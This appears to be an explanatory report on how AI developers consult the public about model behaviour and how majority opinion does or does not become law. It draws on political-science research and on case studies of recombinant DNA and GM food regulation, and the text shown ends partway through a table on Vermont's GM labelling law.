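Anthropic trained its early Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. During training, a model judges possible answers against the principles, and those judgments shape what it learns. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a joint project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI, Anthropic let members of the public write such a list. The paper of the same name (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited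 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements through Polis, an online tool, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it:

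score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. One with 98% support in group A and 60% in group B scores only 0.59, even if group A is nine times as large, so that 94% of all participants agree. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. They chose that threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The formula prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also drops the subjects on which people disagree most, so someone else has to settle those.

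Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about as well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution. The public's model was an experiment, separate from Claude. However, Anthropic said in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

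OpenAI began in May 2023 by giving outsiders grants to try out methods of consulting the public. It then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its products, as the technology site OODA Loop reported. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes that team's main published exercise. Participants ranked four possible replies to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour.

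On average, the participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preference data. It might therefore have agreed with people fairly often whatever the rulebook contained, which makes the 80% figure weaker evidence of support for the rulebook.

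OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of AI. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest, either on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Meta's forums take more of each participant's time. According to Meta, participants study briefing materials, discuss the subject in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer a survey before and after so organisers can see how opinions change. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the process and publishes the results. The study and discussion partly address the objection that people who answer polls have barely thought about AI.

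MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary for the advertising industry, took the 2023 results to mean that people accept chatbots more readily after talking about them, and recommended that companies teach consumers through advertising campaigns. The participants may have become more favourable because they learned something. But Meta helps prepare the briefing materials, and even accurate materials can influence people by leaving things out.

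### Data use, autonomy and release speed

None of these exercises gave the public a binding decision on data use, autonomy or release speed. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey dealt only with how a model answers. The Polis moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution could not give a chatbot that ability. They would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic release models more slowly. OpenAI's participants could judge only the prompts and replies that OpenAI had selected.

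Meta's forums dealt more directly with autonomy. In 2024 participants discussed how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users". The question was worded as if it were settled that agents should be proactive and that Meta may use the personal data needed to tailor them, so anyone who disagreed had to object to the question itself. The November 2025 forum, which also involved Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and other companies, had a more open question about how people should use agents.

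To inform that forum, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than a thousand people in several regions. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks permission in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if it works more slowly. The organisation does not explain there how it recruited respondents, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that people would object to automated approval of payments, though not necessarily to automated approval of programmers' commands.

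Anthropic's own survey asked about data and speed, but it collected only opinions. Most respondents (56%) wanted the government to play more than a minimal part in protecting privacy. Respondents also chose up to three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for AI companies came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%, while 27% chose slowing development for safety. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast probably do not consider a slowdown one of their top three remedies.

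In its response, Anthropic pointed to laws it had already proposed, including mandatory independent testing of the most capable models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. These proposals match the respondents' wish for government involvement, and laws would also bind Anthropic's rivals. But Anthropic's summary of the proposals omits legal liability, the most popular measure. The company also did not mention any change to its own practices, although it could turn its training toggle off by default without a law.

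### Arguments for and against consultation

Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues on democratic grounds that people affected by a policy should have a say in it and know the reasons for it. There is also a practical argument for consultation, since developers set defaults for hundreds of millions of people whose wishes are hard to guess. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examines what 1,500 people in 75 countries said, in their own words, about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it. Some of those people meant cited sources, some meant expert opinion, and others wanted the model to include unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should seem human and how strict its safety limits should be.

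The respondents were English-speaking online workers, and two people classifying the same answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate, but the disagreements are clear without them. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between two answers. These choices do not record why someone preferred an answer, or whether they want that kind of answer always or only on request. OpenAI collected written reasons along with its rankings, and in one case these helped a researcher notice that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference an automated method had missed. Consultation can therefore improve a model even when the company makes every decision itself.

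Critics can object that a company chooses the subject, the participants and the method of combining answers, and may then ignore the result. OpenAI responds that its participants judged each of the model's replies in isolation, without considering, for example, how permission to write erotica might affect children, or how political messages tailored to individuals might manipulate people on a large scale. That is a good reason for expert review, particularly as a thousand survey participants have no mandate from everybody else, but it does not explain why the company should consult the public only about a model's replies. Participants could weigh these risks too if organisers gave them the time and information, as Meta's forums try to do.

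Developers also point to their openness. OpenAI released its participants' answers as a public dataset, and Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, writes that Meta publishes its results for other companies, researchers and governments to use. Publication makes it easier to notice when a company ignores what people asked for, provided it also records its decisions. OpenAI did this in part by describing proposals it had adopted and proposals it had rejected. Anthropic promises more generally, on its *Societal Impacts* page, that it turns its research findings into changes to Claude.

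Meta told Democracy Technologies, which reports on digital tools for public participation, that its "commitment is very real". Meta promises to update its overview of the forums with their effects on its decisions. In March 2026 the only product change the overview listed was "mute assist". This automatic speech-detection tool for Meta's virtual worlds came out of a 2022 forum on bullying.

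## How public opinion becomes law, or fails to

Developers who consult the public still make the final decision themselves, so people who want a practice stopped usually need a law, a court ruling or pressure from a large customer. Political scientists have spent decades measuring how often laws follow public opinion, and their results give a rough idea of what a majority that opposes a practice can expect.

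### How often policy follows the majority

Researchers measure the link between opinion and policy in two ways. *Responsiveness* means that policy moves when opinion moves, or is stricter where people want it stricter. *Congruence* means that policy matches what the majority wants. A government can be responsive without being congruent. Suppose a rule has 55%, 65% and 75% support in three states, and each state adopts it only when support passes 70%. Only the most supportive state has the rule, so policy responds to opinion, but the other two states go against their majorities.

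Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, identified changes in Americans' policy preferences from 1935 to 1979 and checked whether policy had changed in the same direction. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates this kind of test by asking whether the space budget declines when support for spending on space exploration does. Page and Shapiro found that policy and opinion often moved together, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

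They warned against concluding that all of American politics is this responsive. One reason for caution is that their method counts only changes in opinion, so it misses a majority that wants the same thing for forty years and never gets it. It would also miss the rise in concern about AI in 2023, because concern is not a preference for any particular policy.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National polls rarely include enough people from small states, so Lax and Phillips estimated how opinion varied with traits such as age, race and education, then applied those estimates to each state's population. They found that policy was responsive, meaning that states where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it. But policy was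 congruent, meaning that it matched what the state's majority wanted, only about half the time.

That is a poor result, because a state choosing between two options by tossing a coin would also match its majority half the time. Matsusaka (2010) studied ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, only nine points better than chance. Individual legislators seem to do a little better than the system as a whole. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. A bill with majority support can still die because nobody brings it to a vote or because a governor vetoes it.

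Public opinion is more likely to become law when the issue is prominent and the majority is large. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips, confirmed the mismatch between state policy and majority opinion with newer data but found some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was lopsided.

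### Whose opinion counts

Policy can match majority opinion without being caused by it, because politicians may have been responding to another group that wanted the same thing. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) tried to separate these influences. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the opinions of people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter group to represent economic elites.

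They also measured which side organised groups took, using a list of powerful lobbies and industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

net alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

A group that only leans one way counts half as much as one with a strong position. Each extra group on the same side changes the score less than the one before. With no groups in favour, one strong opponent gives a score of −0.69 and five give −1.79.

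Gilens and Page found a clear relationship between average citizens' opinions and policy when they looked at those opinions alone, but it almost disappeared once they accounted for elites and organised groups. The table gives the estimated chance that a proposal became policy as support from one of these varied and the others stayed neutral.

| Whose support varies | Chance with low support | Chance with high support |
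|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Organised groups | 16% | 47% |

Business groups as a whole had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups such as unions. A single business group was about as influential as a single membership group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in a typical dispute. Business groups' positions were slightly negatively correlated with what average citizens wanted.

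Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually agree. Their opinions in these data have a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Enns and Wlezien add that different groups' preferences tend to move in parallel over time, so a politician who follows one group partly follows the others.

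Gilens and Page anticipated part of this. They accepted that ordinary people often get what they want, but called it "democracy by coincidence" when it happens only because elites want it too. The 185 disagreements also don't settle the question, because many were small differences on either side of 50%. Still, the critics have a good case that the near-zero figure for average citizens is too precise to trust. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so other causes could explain much of the rest.

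The dispute is mainly about income, and it does less to weaken the findings that organised groups influence policy and that existing policy has an advantage over proposed changes. Those two findings bear more directly on technology companies. Narrow majorities in favour of change got it about 30% of the time, and even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A company whose practice is already legal needs only to prevent a new law, while its critics have to get one through both houses of Congress and past the president.

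### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed a model of how opinion reacts once policy does change. People may have only a vague idea of how much policy they want, but they can say whether they want more or less than there is now. If *P*\* is the level of policy the public prefers and *P* is the actual level, the public's wish for more is

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

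A positive *R* means that people want more, and a negative *R* that they want less. The model has a second half, in which politicians respond to the earlier demand. In its simplest form, with *b* for how strongly they respond, it is

change in *P* = *b* × previous *R*

Suppose the public's preferred strictness for a technology is 70 on a 100-point scale and the actual strictness is 40, so *R* is 30. If *b* is two-thirds, lawmakers raise strictness by 20 points to 60, and *R* falls to 10. Demand for regulation has dropped by two-thirds, although nobody's preference has changed. A pollster who asked only whether the rules should be stricter might wrongly conclude that people had come to like the technology more.

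| Situation | Preferred level (*P*\*) | Actual level (*P*) | Wish for more (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a law | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After a law | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After a further round | 70 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| No law, but people get used to the practice | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The last row shows that polls alone cannot distinguish regulation from quiet acceptance, because *R* falls to 10 in both cases. An observer also has to check whether the rules changed.

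Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on American government spending between 1977 and 1991. Each year a survey asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in several areas. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the "too much" percentage from the "too little" percentage. When Congress raised defence funding by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. The level of defence spending people preferred also rose when dislike of the Soviet Union grew.

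People responded to total spending on education, health, welfare, cities and the environment, but only about a fifteenth as strongly as they did to defence spending. They showed no detectable reaction to spending on most of the individual programmes, probably because the news seldom covered it. The defence result comes from only 15 years of data, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the contrast is large.

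The model can therefore fail when salience is low, either because people do not know what the rules are and so cannot adjust their demands to them, or because politicians have little to fear from a demand that hardly affects anyone's vote. If *b* is only 0.1 in the example above, lawmakers raise strictness by 3 points in the first round, and *R* takes 11 rounds to fall below 10, or 22 years if each round is a two-year Congress. A more urgent issue can also reduce demand. Wlezien found that when people wanted more defence spending, their support for extra social spending fell, even though nothing suggested that they thought less of schools or hospitals.

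People also react to the policy they think they have. Wlezien found that the public responded to Congress's funding decisions and not separately to the money that agencies later spent. A law that sounds strict but is weakly enforced could therefore reduce demand for stricter rules. If people want strictness at 70 and believe it has risen to 60 when it is 45, they will ask for 10 more points instead of 25. Company pledges might have a similar effect, though Wlezien did not study them.

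When applied to technology, the model also has to account for changes in the technology itself. A rule written for a chatbot may do little to control an agent that can send emails and spend money. The same rule then provides less control, and *R* may rise even though what people want hasn't changed. The numbers here are only illustrations, because surveys measure *R* roughly and rarely measure *P*\* at all. In the 2025 survey, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, so net demand for more regulation was 14 points. That figure indicates the direction of demand, but not how strict a law should be.

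### Triggering events and the loss of attention

Majorities can object to a practice for years without politicians acting, and then a scandal or accident gets a law passed within months. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that change is most likely when people see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. A *triggering event*, such as a scandal or accident, can make people see the problem and help make the politics favourable, but the proposal usually has to exist already.

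News about the sedative thalidomide got an American drug law passed in 1962, but the law's contents came largely from proposals prepared for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his reform bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Then newspapers reported that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a stronger version of the bill that October. Its best-known provision made companies prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Kefauver's main proposals on prices did not survive.

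Public attention to a problem rarely lasts. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts or activists know about a problem but the public pays little attention. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving it quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would require, including from themselves. Some become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes the problem's place. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

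Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the burst of enthusiasm usually survive it. Objectors may therefore get a lasting institution if they have a bill ready when an event happens. If they start drafting only afterwards, the public may have lost interest by the time they finish.

He expected this cycle mainly for problems that seriously harm only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting enough to hold attention. AI fits the second condition well, since half of American adults use chatbots, but new models and incidents keep it in the news, so the third applies poorly. Public concern about AI has also lasted, though few people seem to vote on it.

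### Why a small industry often beats a large majority

The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups find it hard to organise even when their members agree. Suppose a proposed rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit 200 million people by $10 each. The rule is worth having, because it costs $1 billion in total and brings $2 billion in benefits. Each company would spend several million dollars to defeat it. But a citizen who spends an evening writing to a senator gives up more than $10 worth of time, has almost no effect on the outcome, and gets the benefit anyway if other people do the work. This is the *free-rider problem*, and if everyone reasons this way, the companies face no organised opposition.

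Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E.E. Schattschneider's view that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and has low visibility. Once a dispute becomes prominent, a politician can win votes by taking the public's side, and a company's lobbying may become embarrassing news.

General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a young lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused American carmakers of neglecting safety. The company's president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law within six months. The law passed even though drivers had not overcome the free-rider problem by organising themselves. Nader did the work for them, senators saw an opportunity, and General Motors created a scandal by investigating him.

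Sometimes the objectors are themselves an organised industry. Britain's creative industries had money and staff, and their legal rights were at stake, when they blocked the government's opt-out plan for AI training. Chatbot users who dislike developers training on their conversations have no comparable organisation, and each loses little by doing nothing. This difference in organisation probably explains the two outcomes better than any difference in the size of the majority.

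### Six conditions for judging a case

This research suggests six things to check when a majority objects to a technology and its developers carry on.

| Condition | What to check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Whether people vote, buy or campaign on the issue | High salience makes politicians and companies respond |
| Avoidability | Whether people can recognise the product and easily do without it | Easy avoidance helps a boycott but can weaken demand for a law |
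| Visible benefit | Whether the public sees a gain for itself or only for the company | A personal gain encourages acceptance |
| Triggering event | Whether a widely reported incident has occurred while a proposal was ready | An event can turn existing concern into law |
| Organised opponents | Whether any group has the money, staff or legal standing to keep fighting | Organisation keeps pressure up after attention fades |
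| Blocking institution | Whether a court, regulator, legislature or major buyer can stop the practice | Without one, backlash may change nothing |

The ease of avoiding an AI product can either increase or reduce pressure for change. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving a company from staying and complaining. If leaving is easy, as with a chatbot subscription, a company may lose enough customers to change its policy. But the people who care most are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less. If leaving is difficult, as it is for many people whose employers use AI to evaluate them, people have more reason to demand a law, though they may also become resigned.

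People tolerate more when they can see a benefit. ChatGPT users, for example, were more open to uses of their conversations that helped them directly. An expected benefit, such as a cure for a disease, wins less tolerance than one people already have, and a company that promises cures for years without delivering any may lose the public's goodwill.

A slow legislature or overworked regulator can help objectors in one industry and defeat them in another, depending on what happens if it does nothing. A new drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so delay favours the cautious, but most software goes on sale without anyone's permission, so delay favours the developer.

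Nobody has worked out how much weight each condition deserves, and adding them up to a score out of six would be misleading. A well-funded lawsuit can stop a practice that few people have heard of, and a salient issue may lead to no change if no institution has the power to act. The conditions also influence each other, since a triggering event raises salience and may bring in new opponents. Conditions that fit are easy to find once the outcome is known, so a fairer test is to assess a case using only the information available beforehand.

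### Why famous precedents give no odds

Historians and journalists write about disputes in which something happened. If most people disliked a technology, complained and then got used to it, there may be no court records, hearings or books about it. A list of well-known precedents will therefore overrepresent cases of backlash and regulation.

Suppose most people objected to 100 technologies, and 10 were eventually regulated while the other 90 were quietly accepted. If writers later remember eight of the regulated technologies and two of the accepted ones, 80% of the cases they remember will be ones that led to regulation. The true share, or *base rate*, is 10%.

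The same bias can exaggerate the importance of a condition. Suppose that eight of the 10 regulated technologies had a triggering event, but so did 40 of the 90 that people quietly accepted:

| | Regulation | Quiet acceptance | Share regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| No triggering event | 2 | 50 | 4% |

In this example, a triggering event makes regulation about four times as likely, but five out of six such events still lead to no regulation. Someone who studied only the regulated cases would see a triggering event in 80% of them and might expect the next scandal to produce a law. The numbers are invented because nobody has the complete list of disputed technologies needed to calculate real ones.

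The disputes over genetic engineering, research on human tissue and health records, and animal experiments are all famous, so they cannot show how often a majority that dislikes a technology gets its way. They can still show how a scandal, a lawsuit or a supermarket's decision changed a practice, and comparing countries or periods within one dispute can show which conditions mattered.

Gilens and Page come closer to a base rate because they started from survey questions and included the proposals that failed. They found that changes with 80% public support were adopted 43% of the time. That figure is probably too high for obscure practices, because pollsters mostly ask about proposals that are already prominent. It also covers only federal policy within four years of a poll, and leaves out boycotts, state laws and Supreme Court rulings.

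## Genetic engineering and genetically modified food

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating *recombinant DNA*. They first used it under rules they had largely written themselves. Twenty years later, companies put genetically modified (GM) ingredients into food. European supermarkets removed these ingredients, but American farmers eventually planted GM varieties on nearly all their maize and soybean land. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which also alarmed many people in the 1970s, became an ordinary medical treatment.

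### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off the experiments after a colleague worried that such genes could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

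In July 1974, a committee led by Berg published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to pause some experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks. Researchers everywhere complied. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the pause covered only the experiments the committee thought most dangerous, those that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant.

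The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. About 150 scientists attended (Time counts 134), along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) acknowledged that the technique had no practical application yet, so the pause delayed some research but took no product off the market.

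The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work in the field, released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They required two kinds of containment for each type of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and showers on the way out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their grants, but the guidelines did not bind a company that took no federal money.

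On the day NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard University's plan for a new laboratory. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a review board of residents, including a nurse and a social worker. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

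The board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions, and the Cambridge City Council agreed on 7 February 1977. The council made the NIH guidelines local law and added its own requirements. Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay to research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at seven months.

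The ordinance does not seem to have driven the industry away. In 1980 the council revived the board to consider commercial manufacturing, as McKibben (1980) reported in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, and Cambridge later became a centre of biotechnology. Cambridge Day, a local news site, says the debate led to the industry's growth there, but this probably overstates its effect, since companies had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT anyway.

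Congress never passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but universities and scientific societies lobbied against them, and new experiments suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to spread or cause disease. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the main Senate bill, withdrew his support that September. NIH relaxed its guidelines in late 1978 and several more times in the following years. Cambridge did pass a local law, although the National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local proposal became law.

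The scientists' self-restraint helped to prevent a federal law, but it had also created much of the demand for one, because residents and politicians learned about the risks from the scientists' own warnings. Congress took up its bills only after NIH had issued the guidelines, so legislators who doubted that Congress should write laboratory rules could point to a system that was already working. The bills might still have passed if a laboratory worker had fallen seriously ill, or if the new experiments had shown that the bacteria were dangerous. Restraint was also unusually easy to organise, because a small profession did the work, one agency funded most of it, and nobody was yet selling anything.

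### GM food in Europe

In February 1996, the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway introduced a purée made from GM tomatoes, the first GM food that many Europeans could buy. The tins were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and for a time they outsold it.

GM soybeans, which arrived from the United States that autumn, had a very different reception. Monsanto had engineered them to survive its weedkiller Roundup. This trait helped farmers but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit. Exporters mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so food companies could not tell which products contained them, and European Union (EU) law did not yet require a label. Soy was an ingredient in a large share of processed food, including bread, margarine and chocolate.

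The timing was bad for the industry. In March 1996, after years of assurances that British beef was safe, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. Other scientists criticised his methods, but the story kept GM food in the news. A scandal over dioxin in Belgian chickens and eggs followed in 1999.

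Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, found that support for GM food fell in most member states between 1996 and 1999. In its 2001 survey, 95% of respondents wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 71% did not want GM food at all. Respondents were agreeing with statements read out by an interviewer, which tends to raise the figures. In 2010, about 61% disagreed that governments should encourage GM food and 23% agreed, an opinion margin of 38 points.

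Shops acted before lawmakers did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. In 1999, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco made similar decisions, as did the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. Sainsbury's joined Carrefour of France and other chains in a group to find non-GM supplies. Shops also stopped selling the GM tomato purée, although many customers had bought it knowing it was GM.

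Governments also held up approvals. EU law required a separate approval for each GM crop, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a type of GM sweetcorn. No legal text established this halt, but it still kept new GM crops off the market because companies could not sell them without approval.

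New European labelling rules took effect in April 2004. A food needs a label if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM, or if the producer used GM material deliberately. Refined oil from GM crops needs a label even if no test can find altered DNA in it. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, and European farmers continued to import millions of tonnes of GM soy every year for feed.

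The latest EU law loosens the rules for gene editing, which changes an organism's DNA at chosen points, often without adding genes from another species. A 2018 court ruling had put gene editing under the existing GM law (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques*, 2026). The Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023. The European Parliament approved them on 17 June 2026, and they entered into force on 16 July (Brunton, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026). Most will apply from July 2028.

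Under the new law, a plant's regulation depends on its final genetic make-up rather than the method used to produce it, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If a check shows that a plant's changes resemble those of conventional breeding, regulators treat it like a conventional plant (European Commission, *New genomic techniques*), and it needs no separate label (Irish Farmers Journal, *Gene edited crops get closer to market*). Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, approval and a GM label. Campaign groups call the law backdoor deregulation, while the seed companies Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted this approach (AgNavigator, *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules*, 2026).

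By then, the public was paying less attention to genetic modification. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey on food safety, about a quarter of respondents chose GM ingredients as one of their main concerns. More chose pesticides or antibiotics, and very few chose gene editing. Twenty-two years after opponents won strict labelling, the EU could exempt a related technology without anything like the protests of the 1990s.

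### GM food in the United States

In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that GM food needed no special label unless it differed from ordinary food in some important way, such as containing an allergen. Companies normally consulted the agency before selling a new GM crop, but the law did not require them to. Farmers began planting GM soybeans and maize widely in 1996, and by 2014 GM varieties covered about 90% of the land planted with each crop. Most Americans ate ingredients from these crops, such as corn syrup and soybean oil, usually without knowing it.

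They might have objected if they had known. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults thought GM food was generally unsafe to eat and 37% thought it was safe, while 88% of the scientists Pew surveyed considered it safe. An ABC News poll in 2001 and a *New York Times* poll in 2013 both found that 93% of Americans wanted GM food labelled.

Most people do not seem to have felt strongly about labels, though. In 2013 William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University asked Americans what extra information they would like on food labels, and only 7% mentioned GM food unprompted. When asked directly, 73% said GM labels should be mandatory. In a January 2015 survey by the economist Jayson Lusk, 82% supported mandatory labels on GM food, and 80% supported labels on food containing DNA. Nearly all food contains DNA, so some people evidently say yes to any label that sounds like a warning.

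A campaign could change such lightly held views. In one poll in September 2012, 61% of Californian voters supported Proposition 37, a ballot measure to require labels. Its opponents, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as its supporters, and argued that labels would make food more expensive. In November, 51% of voters rejected the measure.

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, without a ballot measure, and the law took effect on 1 July 2016. A company that sold food nationally could print separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people, stop selling there, or label its products everywhere. Several large manufacturers, including General Mills and Kellogg, decided to label everywhere and pressed Congress for a single national rule. Congress passed one in July 2016 that overrode Vermont's law.

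The federal law was weaker than the Vermont law it replaced. It let companies disclose GM ingredients with a symbol or a scannable code instead of words on the package. The Agriculture Department's rules, which became mandatory in 2022, used the less familiar term "bioengineered" and exempted refined ingredients without detectable altered DNA. Large majorities had wanted labels for at least 15 years, but Congress acted only after Vermont's law made the lack of a federal rule inconvenient for the food industry.

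### What Vermont's labels did to opposition

Food companies and many scientific organisations opposed mandatory labels because shoppers might take them as a sign of danger. Supporters thought labels could reassure people by giving them more control. Vermont's short-lived labelling law let researchers see what happened in real shops.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States. Three surveys took place before the mandatory labels appeared and two afterwards. Respondents in Vermont rated the use of GM organisms in food from 1 (strongly support) to 5 (strongly oppose). Respondents elsewhere rated their concern about GM food as a health hazard on a similar scale.

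The researchers used a method called *difference-in-differences*. It subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in Vermont, on the assumption that without labels both would have changed by the same amount. Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.854 to 3.617, while concern elsewhere rose from 3.229 to 3.273:

effect = (3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) ≈ −0.28

That is a modest fall on a five-point scale. The study's headline result, a 19% reduction in opposition, comes from a more elaborate model that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to have different trends and estimates a fall of 0.59. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared. The model projects this rise and counts the gap between projected and actual opposition as an effect of the labels, but three surveys are a weak basis for projecting a trend.

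The separate survey averages give more reason for caution:

| Survey | Vermont, opposition | Rest of US, concern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

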